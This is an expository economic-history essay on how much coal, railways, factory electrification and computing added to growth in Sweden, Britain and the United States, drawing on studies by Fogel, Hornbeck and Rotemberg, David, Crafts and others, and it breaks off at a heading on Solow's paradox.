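Stern and Kander used two centuries of Swedish data to test the idea of an energy ceiling on growth. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between energy and a combination of labour and capital at 0.64 to 0.69, which makes energy a complement. In a simulation that held energy use at its 1800 level, income per head in 2000 was 42% of its actual value. With no improvement in how productively people used energy, it was 24%. When they also froze the quality of fuels, income fell to a third of its 1800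 level. Stern and Kander call these scenarios unrealistic, since saving, population and invention would all have responded, but the simulations show how much income can depend on an input that now takes a small share of spending. The value of energy in Sweden, including food and firewood, fell from about 90% of GDP in 1800 to just above 10% in 2000.

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, conclude the opposite, that England's coal reserves contributed negligibly to incomes. Part of their evidence is the rent that mining companies paid landowners. An owner who expects coal to become much more expensive to extract does better to leave it in the ground, unless a miner offers a high rent now. In an early draft, Clark and Jacks calculated that steeply rising costs would have pushed rents to about 42% of the price at the pithead, but actual rents in north-east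 England averaged about 10%. Some colliery owners paid £300 a year for 42 years to keep a competing pit closed, which would have been pointless if its coal had been gaining value underground. Clark and Jacks infer that miners could have produced far more coal at almost any time before 1760, and that output grew because demand did. Coal did not become cheaper at the pithead between the 1740s and the 1860s, but its real price in London nearly halved because shipping costs and taxes fell.

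Low rents show that coal was plentiful, but whether the economy could have managed without it depends on the alternatives. According to Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, Clark and Jacks argue that Britain could have imported wood from the Baltic at about twice the cost of coal. Energy made up around 25% of British costs in 1800. With that share and an elasticity of 0.65, the formula for a change in price implies that doubling the cost of energy would have lowered output by about 17%, a serious loss but one that 17 years of growth at 1.1% would reverse. A tenfold rise would have cut output by more than half.

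It seems doubtful that enough wood would have been available at only twice the price of coal. By the 1850s England and Wales drew about 75 times as much energy from coal as they had ever drawn from firewood. Stern and colleagues also object that the calculation leaves out invention. In their model, population growth makes wood scarce, and inventors respond by developing machines that burn coal. If wood starts out abundant and population grows slowly, the economy can keep using wood and grow slowly forever. But historians also disagree about whether wood was scarce. Campop (2025), a Cambridge group that studies population history, lists the scarcity among the persistent myths about Britain's switch to coal.

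Energy's share of British costs fell to around 15% by 1900, while the steam engine's share of income was rising. Steam engines could readily replace water wheels, but neither machines nor workers could readily replace energy. Crafts and Wrigley can therefore both be partly right. Crafts measures the modest gains Britain made from each improvement in steam. Wrigley considers what Britain would have lost if energy had remained scarce, and that loss can be far larger for a complement such as energy.

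City growth provides evidence that does not depend on a model of the whole economy. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, found that European cities near coalfields grew no differently from others before 1750 but substantially faster afterwards. Because growing cities might have encouraged mining, Fernihough and O'Rourke also predicted where coal lay from the location of ancient rock strata, which cities could not influence. The working-paper version credits coal with around 60% of the growth in city populations from 1750 to 1900. Some of those people must have moved from places without coal, so the effect on total income was probably smaller. Stern and colleagues also cite work by Morgan Kelly and others that contradicts the finding.

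Coal may have been necessary for industrialization, but it was not enough. Campop notes that people burned coal in medieval China and in parts of Europe, but it never became the main fuel of a growing economy there. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention".

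## Railways in the United States and Britain

In 1890, moving a ton of goods one mile in the United States cost about 37 times as much by wagon as by rail. Economists starting from the same freight rates have estimated that being without railways would have cost the country anywhere from 2.7% to 27% of that year's GDP. The lowest estimate covers little more than the extra cost of transport. The highest includes losses from having smaller industries and assumes a population two-thirds smaller. British railways, which competed with canals, added at most about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in output per worker.

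### The price of moving a ton

*Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) lists the rates that Robert Fogel used for 1890. Wagons cost 23.1 cents per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile), railways 0.63 cents and riverboats 0.49 cents. Wagons had improved little since early in the century, when road transport cost 30 cents per ton-mile, according to *American Economic History* (Parman, 2018). Boats were slightly cheaper than trains but could serve only places near water. Shippers also paid about 50 cents a ton each time goods moved on to or off a train or boat.

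Suppose a farm lies 10 miles from a railway station and 40 miles from a river, and its customers live 500 miles away.

| Route | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| 10 miles by wagon, then 500 by rail | $6.46 |
| 40 miles by wagon, then 500 by boat | $12.69 |
| 500 miles by wagon | $115.50 |

The average ton of goods was worth roughly $35, so nobody would have sent it 500 miles by wagon. Without the railway, shippers would have used a longer wagon trip to the river and then a boat, which in this example costs twice as much as the train, not 18 times as much. If the farm were also within 10 miles of the river, the boat route would cost $5.76, less than the train.

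By 1910 the price of rail freight had fallen to about a tenth of its 1839 level, before adjusting for inflation, according to Fishlow's *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* (1966). His average for 1890 is higher than Fogel's rate because it covers all rail freight.

| Year | Average rail freight rate (cents per ton-mile) | Rail freight (billion ton-miles) |
|---|---|---|
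| 1839 | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| 1859 | 2.58 | 2.6 |
| 1870 | 2.18 | 11.7 |
| 1890 | 0.92 | 80 |
| 1910 | 0.75 | 255 |

Americans spent about $740 million on rail freight in 1890, or roughly 6% of GDP. They spent more than 300 times as much as in 1839, even though the freight rate had fallen eightfold. As with steam, the rising share could reflect either substitution or new uses.

### Fogel's economy without railways

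Fogel measured the effect of railways on the American economy by their social saving, the amount they saved the country compared with other forms of transport. Many historians before the 1960s had thought it obvious that railways transformed the economy, but Fogel pointed out that their widespread use was little proof of this. If trains had been just as good as boats and very slightly cheaper, they would have taken all the traffic while saving the country almost nothing.

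The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on the alternative. Leunig recounts that Fogel calculated the saving in 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. With boats available, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about 1%. Shorter trips within each region were harder to assess, because many farms were far from any water. Pricing all those trips by wagon can make a railway appear to be worth more to a farm each year than the farm's crops, which is impossible.

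Fogel therefore allowed the economy to adjust. He assumed that farmers would have abandoned some remote land, that local governments would have improved more roads, and that investors would have built 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all. He chose the canal routes from detailed maps, checking the gradients. Depending on which adjustments he included, his estimate of the saving on farm freight within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of GDP.

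Later economists usually quote Fogel's estimate as 2.7% of GDP, but that figure covers only farm goods. He left out passengers, and his rough upper limit for all freight was 4.7%. Albert Fishlow's estimate was about twice that, a difference of some 5% of GDP. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, are around 20% to 40%. But Leunig warns against close comparisons between countries, because each author made different assumptions.

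### Land values and market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, used land prices to study the question. Workers can move to where wages are best and investors can lend anywhere, but land cannot move. If markets work well, people therefore bid up the price of well-connected land, and landowners end up with the gains from better transport.

The obvious test would be to compare counties that had a railway with counties that did not. By 1890, however, railways ran almost everywhere, and a new line also affected distant counties, for instance by bringing competitors to their customers. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore measured each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with people everywhere else:

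market access = sum over all other counties of [population × (trade cost)^(−θ)]

The trade cost is 1 plus the freight charge as a fraction of the goods' value, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. They valued the goods at $35 a ton and estimated θ at 8.22. With these numbers, a city of 100,000 people at the end of the 500-mile journey above adds about 25,000 to the farm's market access by rail, 8,000 by boat and less than one by wagon.

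Donaldson and Hornbeck found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, with and without railways, and estimated how land values responded to market access. They concluded that removing the railways would have reduced land values enough to cost the country 3.2% of GDP a year. This is close to Fogel's 2.7%, but both methods assume that the last worker hired, or the last load of materials bought, adds as much to output as it costs.

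### Industries that were too small

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped that assumption. They digitized census figures on revenue and costs for each manufacturing industry and county in 1860, 1870 and 1880, and studied 1,802 counties. Materials, wages and the cost of capital came to about 80% of manufacturers' revenue. Research on factories of the period suggests that doubling all inputs roughly doubled output. If so, another dollar spent on inputs brought in about $1.25 of revenue (1/0.80).

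In a perfectly competitive market, manufacturers would have expanded until this gap disappeared. Some may have held back because selling more would have meant cutting their prices, and others because they could not borrow. Either way, the country would have gained if they had produced more.

The social saving can then be too low. Suppose a mill sells 1,000 tons of goods a year at $40 a ton. Without the railway, freight would cost $2 a ton more, so the social saving is $2,000. Suppose also that sales would fall steadily to 600 tons as the delivered price rose, and that the inputs no longer needed would produce only as much value elsewhere as they cost. The table compares a mill whose inputs cost $40 a ton with one whose inputs cost $32.

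| Loss without the railway | Inputs cost $40 a ton | Inputs cost $32 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Extra freight on the 600 tons still sold | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Loss to buyers on the other 400 tons, averaging $1 a ton | $400 | $400 |
| Value of the other 400 tons above the cost of their inputs | $0 | $3,200 |
| Total | $1,600 | $4,800 |

The social saving of $2,000 is an upper bound for the first mill, because the mill and its customers can limit the damage by trading less. Trading less makes the damage worse for the second mill, but the national loss depends on where its workers and materials go. If they went to another mill with the same gap, the $3,200 would reappear there.

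Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that industry expanded where market access improved. A county whose access grew by one standard deviation more than others' between 1860 and 1880 had about 19% more revenue as a result, and its surplus of revenue over costs was 20% larger. The growth came from an increase in the number of factories, which did not become noticeably more efficient or larger. The gap between what inputs produced and what they cost did not narrow either.

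Railway companies may have built lines where they expected growth, which would make the effect look too large. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg found similar results when they controlled for railway building in and around each county, so that the comparison relied on changes elsewhere in the network.

They estimated the national loss with a model in which workers, materials and capital can move between counties. With the US population held at its 1890 level, removing the railways would have cost 5.5% of GDP, because production would have shifted to counties where inputs added less to output. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the higher cost of transport itself brings the total to about 8%, three times his estimate. When they allowed the population to be smaller, the loss before adding Fogel's 2.7% rose from 5.5% to 27%.

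### Why the 27% depends on immigration

For the 27% estimate, the model reduces the population until the remaining workers earn the same real wage as workers actually did in 1890, on the reasoning that fewer people would have moved to a poorer America. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also report cases in between.

| US population without railways, compared with 1890 | Loss from the gaps (% of GDP) | Fall in real wages |
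|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5 | 33% |
| 33% smaller | 14 | 22% |
| 51% smaller | 20 | 13% |
| 66% smaller | 27 | none |

Most of the 27% loss can be calculated by multiplying three numbers. Across the whole economy, the gap between the value inputs produced and their cost averaged 13.2% of revenue. Total revenue was 1.6 times GDP, because firms sell to one another. In the model, input use falls by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms. Multiplying 0.132 × 1.6 × 1.11 gives 0.234, which is equivalent to a loss of 21%. The other 6 points come from production shifting to counties with smaller gaps. Cheap machine cognition could produce the same kind of gain if it acted as an addition to the workforce.

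A 66% smaller population seems too extreme, because immigrants and their American-born white children made up only about a third of the population in 1890. Removing all of them gives a loss of 14%. The 51% case assumes that people would have responded to opportunities in America as readily as Americans moved between counties within a decade, but crossing an ocean is harder.

The 27% is also not a fall in output per person. Workers in the model receive a fixed share of each county's output, so output per worker hardly changes if real wages stay the same. The people missing from the United States would have produced something in other countries, so the world loses less than the United States does. If the population is unchanged, GDP falls by about 8%, and so does GDP per person. Even that may understate the fall in living standards, because real wages in that case fall by a third as people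 crowd into places near water and pay more for goods.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no comparable cost data for farms and other businesses, so they assumed the gaps there were the same as in local manufacturing. If there were no gaps outside manufacturing, the 27% would fall to 16.5%. Any costs the census missed would also make the gaps look too large. Still, the gaps they measured are not unusual, and Hornbeck notes that the modern American economy has larger ones.

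Paul David had made a related objection to Fogel in 1969. He argued that cheaper transport would let other industries grow and lower their costs by producing on a larger scale, which could make the benefits ten times the social saving, but he gave no examples of such industries. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. However, Leunig also cites an estimate by Crafts that imperfect competition would raise the benefits of cheaper transport in Britain in the late 1990s by only about 10%, so gaps between price and cost don't necessarily multiply the benefits much. The American multiplier is so large because the model adds so many workers and materials to the economy.

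Canals would have been a poor replacement for railways in this model. Fogel's 5,000 extra miles of canal reduce the loss only from 27% to 23.5%, because so many counties would still have depended on wagons. The gains from railways also built up over decades. The loss in 1890 would have been 22% with only the railways that existed in 1850, 16% with those of 1860, 10% with those of 1870 and 3% with those of 1880.

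Railway companies received very little of this benefit. Their network had cost about $8.1 billion, and in 1890 it earned its owners $285 million, a return of 3.5%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add $414 million for higher farmland values and $3.2 billion for the 27% gain in productivity. Together these amounts give a social return of 48% a year, and the railways received 7% of the total. These figures depend on immigration as well. Replacing the 27% with 5.5% and leaving the other amounts unchanged cuts the social return to about 17%. That is still nearly five times the owners' return, so private investors had much less reason to build railways than the country did.

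### British railways

The first major British line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the main routes were in place, with about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of GDP. Crafts divides the railways' contribution to growth into the effects of more railway capital per worker and of rising productivity in the railways.

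| Period | More railway capital | More productive railways | Total | Railway revenue (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 6 |

*The middle three columns give percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker.*

Together, these contributions raised output per worker by about 12% over 80 years. At their peak, railways provided most of steam's contribution to growth. They reached that peak within 40 years of the first major line, about half the time stationary engines took to become important after Watt's patent. The early gains came mainly from laying track. Later, between 1850 and 1870, the railways' productivity rose by 3.5% a year. After 1870 investment slowed and productivity growth fell to 1% a year, so railways added less to growth even though they took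 a larger share of spending.

Crafts notes that before 1850 railways did little to change where firms located, because canals had already helped Birmingham and Manchester grow into industrial centres. The social saving on British freight was also modest. Leunig reports an estimate of 4.1% of national income in 1865.

The social saving overstates the benefit of railways to passengers. James Foreman-Peck estimated that by 1865 rail travel cost at most an eighth as much as stagecoach travel had, and that each 1% fall in price led people to travel about 1.3% more. Leunig calculates that, on those figures, the social saving would be 4.5 times the true gain to passengers. For American freight, the social saving may instead understate the benefit, because cheaper transport also enlarged industries that had been too small.

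The same fall in price can therefore have an effect ten times larger or smaller, depending on what else in the economy can adjust. The estimates for light, steam and British railways all assume that inputs are worth what they cost, and none includes growth in the workforce caused by the technology, so they can be compared with the low American estimates rather than the 27%.

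## Electric power in American factories

The real price of electric power in the United States fell roughly fivefold between 1892 and 1920. Economic historians credit electricity with much of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, but the saving on power alone could hardly have mattered because factories spent so little on energy. The largest gains came from rearranging factories once each machine had its own motor. This change took about 40 years from the first use of a motor in a factory, and economists disagree about whether the delay came from the difficulty of rebuilding factories or the slow spread of cheap power.

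### From one engine to many motors

In most factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this system. The engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts overhead turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped work until someone repaired it.

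Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The change made sense for small workshops, because small steam engines wasted fuel, and for mills that could draw power from a dam some distance away. For most large plants, steam was still cheaper.

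In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let managers shut down one department while the others kept working, and put workshops in separate wings that a central shaft could not easily reach. It also typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%.

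The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and did away with line shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines. A motor shared by a group of machines could be fairly small because they rarely all needed full power at once, but separate motors each had to meet their own machine's peak demand. Unit drive therefore required five to seven times as much motor capacity, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. He inferred the date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities, because nobody collected statistics on it.

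### Why unit drive paid most

Devine estimates that driving the machinery was about 5% of a factory's production costs, and energy only 0.5% to 3%. The formula for a large fall in price gives a gain of at most about 8% for a complement with a 5% cost share, even if the input becomes free. But in 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old shafts.

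Much of the gain came from moving materials over shorter distances. Under the old system, the shafts determined where each machine stood, so workers often had to carry a part back and forth across the building. With unit drive, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that handling materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, several times what the factory spent on energy.

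Removing the shafts also made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. Machines ran at a steadier speed because there were no long belts to slip, and a breakdown usually stopped only one machine.

Factories often needed new buildings to get the full benefit. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive made single-storey factories practical, with materials moving in a line from one end to the other. These buildings could also be lighter and cheaper because they did not have to support heavy shafting. But an owner whose old plant still worked well usually lost money by replacing it. Machines also had to change, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive.

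Some gains were available in old buildings. The US Government Printing Office, for example, fitted in 40 more presses without adding any floor area.

### The surge of the 1920s

In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity by the late 1980s. He pointed out that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half of that power. The table shows the spread of motors alongside manufacturing productivity, using Devine's figures.

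| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the first two decades and by 72% in the third. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Nearly all industries also began to need less capital per unit of output, as one would expect if factories were removing shafts and moving materials through faster.

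The price of power fell fastest just before the surge. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Utilities were building large power stations with steam turbines and linking them into regional networks. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for nearly two-thirds of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities powered more than half of it.

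David also argues that a cost-saving technology should add most to productivity growth only after half of its potential users have adopted it. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the share of production that switches each year peaks at around the halfway point. This helps explain why the early gains were small, but it cannot explain the surge in the 1920s by itself. Motors' share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points from 1909 to 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade, so productivity should have grown about equally in both. David thinks the difference was mainly due to the switch to unit drive, because he found that the surge was strongly associated with its spread.

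Other changes happened at the same time. David and Wright note that industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading in the 1920s, and high investment gave firms many chances to build new plants. Unit drive made some of these changes easier, so it is hard to say how much of the surge would have happened without it.

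### Electricity's contribution to growth

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) applied growth accounting to electricity in the United States, much as he did for steam in Britain.

| Source of growth | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital in electric utilities | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| More electrical equipment in use | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Higher productivity in utilities and in making electrical machinery | 0.06 | 0.05 |
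| Spillovers to manufacturing | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

*Percentage points added each year to the growth of US output.*

The total gain in output over 30 years was about 18%. In the 1920s electricity added more than twice as much each year as steam did at its peak in Britain, and accounted for almost half of the growth in US output per person. Most of electricity's contribution came from spillovers, the gains factories made by reorganizing around unit drive. Without them, electricity would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year even in the 1920s.

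Crafts took the size of the spillovers from a companion to David and Wright's paper. The companion paper compared how far industries adopted unit drive with how much their productivity growth sped up, which implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, a little under half of the total. Manufacturing made up about 30% of GDP, so this works out to 0.7 points a year for the whole economy.

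That estimate is probably too high. Growth of 2.4% a year compounds to 27% over a decade. If unit drive raised a typical factory's output by 20% to 30%, as Crocker reported, nearly every factory would have had to adopt it within those ten years to produce that growth. Industries that adopted it quickly may also have made other improvements quickly, which would inflate the estimate. Crafts also assumed no spillovers before 1919, so his figures cannot show whether reorganization began to raise productivity earlier.

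### Faster gains near hydroelectric plants

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found in *Powering Up Productivity* that electrification brought gains earlier in some places. They used census data from 1890 to 1940 on industries in the counties with America's larger cities. Sending electricity over long distances was difficult and expensive at first, so factories near hydroelectric plants could get cheap power sooner.

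Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, and checked whether the productivity gap between them widened more near hydroelectric plants. Comparing counties alone could mislead, because places near rivers may have prospered for other reasons. If a county was prospering generally, both kinds of industry would benefit and the gap would stay the same. Nationwide progress in a power-intensive industry would widen the gap equally in every county.

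By 1900, the gap in output per worker between industries with high and low power use was already widening more near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a plant had raised productivity growth by 10% in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use, compared with one at the 25th. The gains lasted for decades. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, industries near the plants that used a lot of power were also using more capital, employing fewer skilled craftsmen and more low-skilled workers, and dividing the work among a wider variety of occupations. Factories with cheap power apparently began to reorganize before the 1920s.

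Fiszbein and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% may largely reflect cheaper energy. Their method also misses any benefit that light and heavy users of power shared equally. Better factory layout may have been one, since a plant that used little power could still save a great deal on handling materials.

Damron avoids this problem by studying individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, including 714 cotton mills. He compares each mill with itself over time and finds that mills that adopted electricity increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Additional capital and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker, and the mills did not switch to better products or run more night shifts. Better organization is a plausible explanation for the rest. The results suggest that owners of existing mills could gain a good deal without building a new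 factory. However, some owners may have installed motors because they already expected to grow, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

The share of North Carolina's textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that used water power were slower to switch than those that used steam, probably because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels. Partnerships and individual owners were slower than corporations, which suggests that some could not raise the money. A hydroelectric plant made factories more likely to adopt electricity, but only within about 30 kilometres.

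### Whether the findings conflict

Productivity could rise quickly in some counties while rising slowly in the country as a whole. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, they too found long delays. The early gains appeared once they accounted for which counties had hydropower. If every factory had become 25% more productive as soon as it installed motors, average productivity would still have risen by only about 5% to 7% in each decade from 1899 to 1929, because motors spread slowly. That slow spread is enough to explain why the gains were hard to see before 1919, but not why productivity grew so much faster afterwards.

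The studies also use different measures of productivity. Fiszbein and colleagues measured output per worker, which rises when firms buy more machinery, while David and Wright found a surge in total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for the added capital. From 1899 to 1919, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 28% while output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Workers in places with cheap power could therefore have produced considerably more while national TFP barely grew.

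Evidence from other countries casts doubt on whether electricity reliably produces a surge in productivity. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War and found no general boost to productivity from electric power. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

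These results may partly reflect how far behind the other countries were. For most of the period, American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones, and in 1935 British manufacturers paid about 50% more for it than American ones did. The other four countries did not reach the 1920 American level until the mid-1930s, so a surge like the American one might have come too late to appear in the data. The British industry figures cover only five years, during the recovery from the Depression. Even so, the comparison gives little support to forecasts that assume every country or industry will repeat the American pattern.

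If David is right, cheaper power in 1900 would have achieved little until factory owners had replaced their buildings and machines and learned how to lay them out. Fiszbein and colleagues' results imply that firms could reorganize within about ten years of getting cheap power, and that expanding the grid faster would have brought much of the gain forward. Damron's study supports part of each view, since both distance from a power plant and earlier investment in water power held owners back. Machine cognition reaches most firms over existing networks, so it could raise productivity sooner than electricity did if delivery was the main obstacle. If reorganization was the main obstacle, the wait will depend on how quickly firms can change the way they work.

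## Computing since 1950

An inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 5.6 billion times as much calculation in the early 2000s as in the 1950s. By comparison, the price of light fell about 3,000-fold over two centuries. US productivity grew slowly in the 1970s and 1980s even as computers spread through offices. Information technology, which includes computers, software and communications equipment, sped up productivity growth considerably after 1995, but only for about a decade. Since 2000 computers have earned a shrinking share of business income, which suggests that they are complements to other inputs, though this evidence is weaker than it looks.

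### The cost of a calculation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) priced arithmetic much as he had priced light. His unit is the work done in one second by a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost covers interest and depreciation on the machine, spread over 2,000 hours of use a year, plus running expenses. Early machines did little but add, so for later ones he linked scores on more demanding sets of tasks. To check the index, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

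| Period | Calculations per dollar (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| By hand, about 1850 | 2,200 |
| 1900–39 | 11,000 |
| 1940–49 | 39,000 |
| 1950–59 | 1.3 million |
| 1960–69 | 30 million |
| 1970–79 | 1.7 billion |
| 1980–89 | 21 billion |
| 1990–99 | 48 trillion |
| 2000–06 | 7,300 trillion |

*The figure for the 1950s follows from the growth rates that Nordhaus published. The cost printed in his main table is a hundred times higher, apparently by mistake.*

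Progress was slow before electronics. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. The real cost of a calculation then fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47% a year from 1980 to 2006. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series, some of which share data with the one behind these figures. Most of them show a tenfold gain every five or six years since the 1940s.

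The fall in the cost of computing has slowed in this century. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched the prices of processors to their scores on tests used mainly for servers. The cost of computing on an ordinary processor fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022, a total fall of roughly a hundredfold. One reason for the slowdown is that, after about 2004, engineers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without using more power. Faster chips ran too hot, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps most when programmers can split a job into parts.

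Graphics chips, which now do much of the computing for AI, kept getting cheaper at a faster rate, about 17% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the overall cost of computing has fallen by 4% to 17% a year since 2015, depending on how much work has moved to graphics chips.

### Quality-adjusted prices

Computers change so quickly that comparing the prices of two models a decade apart reveals little. Statisticians therefore estimate a quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a machine with given capabilities. The usual method, called a hedonic index, uses the prices of many models to work out how much buyers pay for more memory, a faster processor and so on. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but has extra features that would have added 25% to last year's price, the index falls by 20%.

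Estimates of how fast computing became cheaper depend heavily on how its price is measured. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002, while the official US index for personal computers fell by about 25% a year over nearly the same period. Over 12 years, the first rate compounds to a thousandfold fall and the second to a 31-fold fall. The official indexes relied on components and features and did not measure how fast a machine completed a task. Computers also do much more than calculate. A Dell computer that sold for $809 in 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the drives, ports, software and case that made up the rest of the price had probably become cheaper more slowly. Since businesses buy whole computers, a well-made index for the whole machine is the better guide to what computing has added to output.

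### What information technology added to growth

In *Information Technology and Productivity*, Oliner and Sichel (2002) estimated how much using IT and producing it each added to US output per hour. Crafts later applied the same method to steam.

From 1996 to 2001, IT capital earned 6.3% of income and its increase added 1.02 percentage points a year to growth, so IT capital per hour worked must have grown by about 16% a year. The IT industries' output was equal to only 2.5% of total output, but their productivity, which Oliner and Sichel inferred from falling prices, grew by about 31% a year, adding another 0.77 points to growth.

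The first three rows of the table give their results, as Crafts summarizes them. The last three come from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), which uses revised data.

| Period | Use of IT | Production of IT | Total from IT | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
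| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 2.43 |
| 1974–95 (revised) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| 1995–2004 (revised) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| 2004–12 (revised) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

*Percentage points a year for US business outside farming, except the last column, which is in percent.*

At its peak, IT added nearly twice as much to annual growth as electricity did in the 1920s, even though only the electricity figure includes spillovers. A small part of IT's lead over the older technologies comes from better price statistics. Crafts calculates that using hedonic prices instead of traditional methods raises IT's contribution by almost 0.2 percentage points a year.

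The boost ended soon after economists had agreed on its cause. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel judged that output per hour could keep growing by 2% to 2.75% a year over roughly the next decade. From 2004 to 2012 it grew by 1.56% a year, the same rate as before 1995. IT's contribution fell by 0.86 percentage points, partly because companies moved production abroad. By 2012 the share of US business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips had fallen more than 70% from its 2000 peak. In a later version of the accounts by Sichel, which also counts research and artistic works as investment, hardware's contribution fell from 1.11 percentage points to 0.38.

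Productivity growth also collapsed in the rest of the economy. Total factor productivity (TFP) outside the IT industries added 0.13 points a year before 1995, 0.90 during the boom and only 0.06 afterward. Many of the businesses that slowed were heavy IT users. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) attributes over 80% of the decline in business productivity growth to manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade, which together accounted for 28% of hours worked.

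### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Productivity had grown slowly since 1973, and increasingly powerful computers apparently did nothing to speed up that growth until the mid-1990s (Nordhaus 2002). Economists call this puzzle Solow's paradox. They have offered three main explanations for it, and have returned to them since growth slowed again after 2004.

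#### Too few computers

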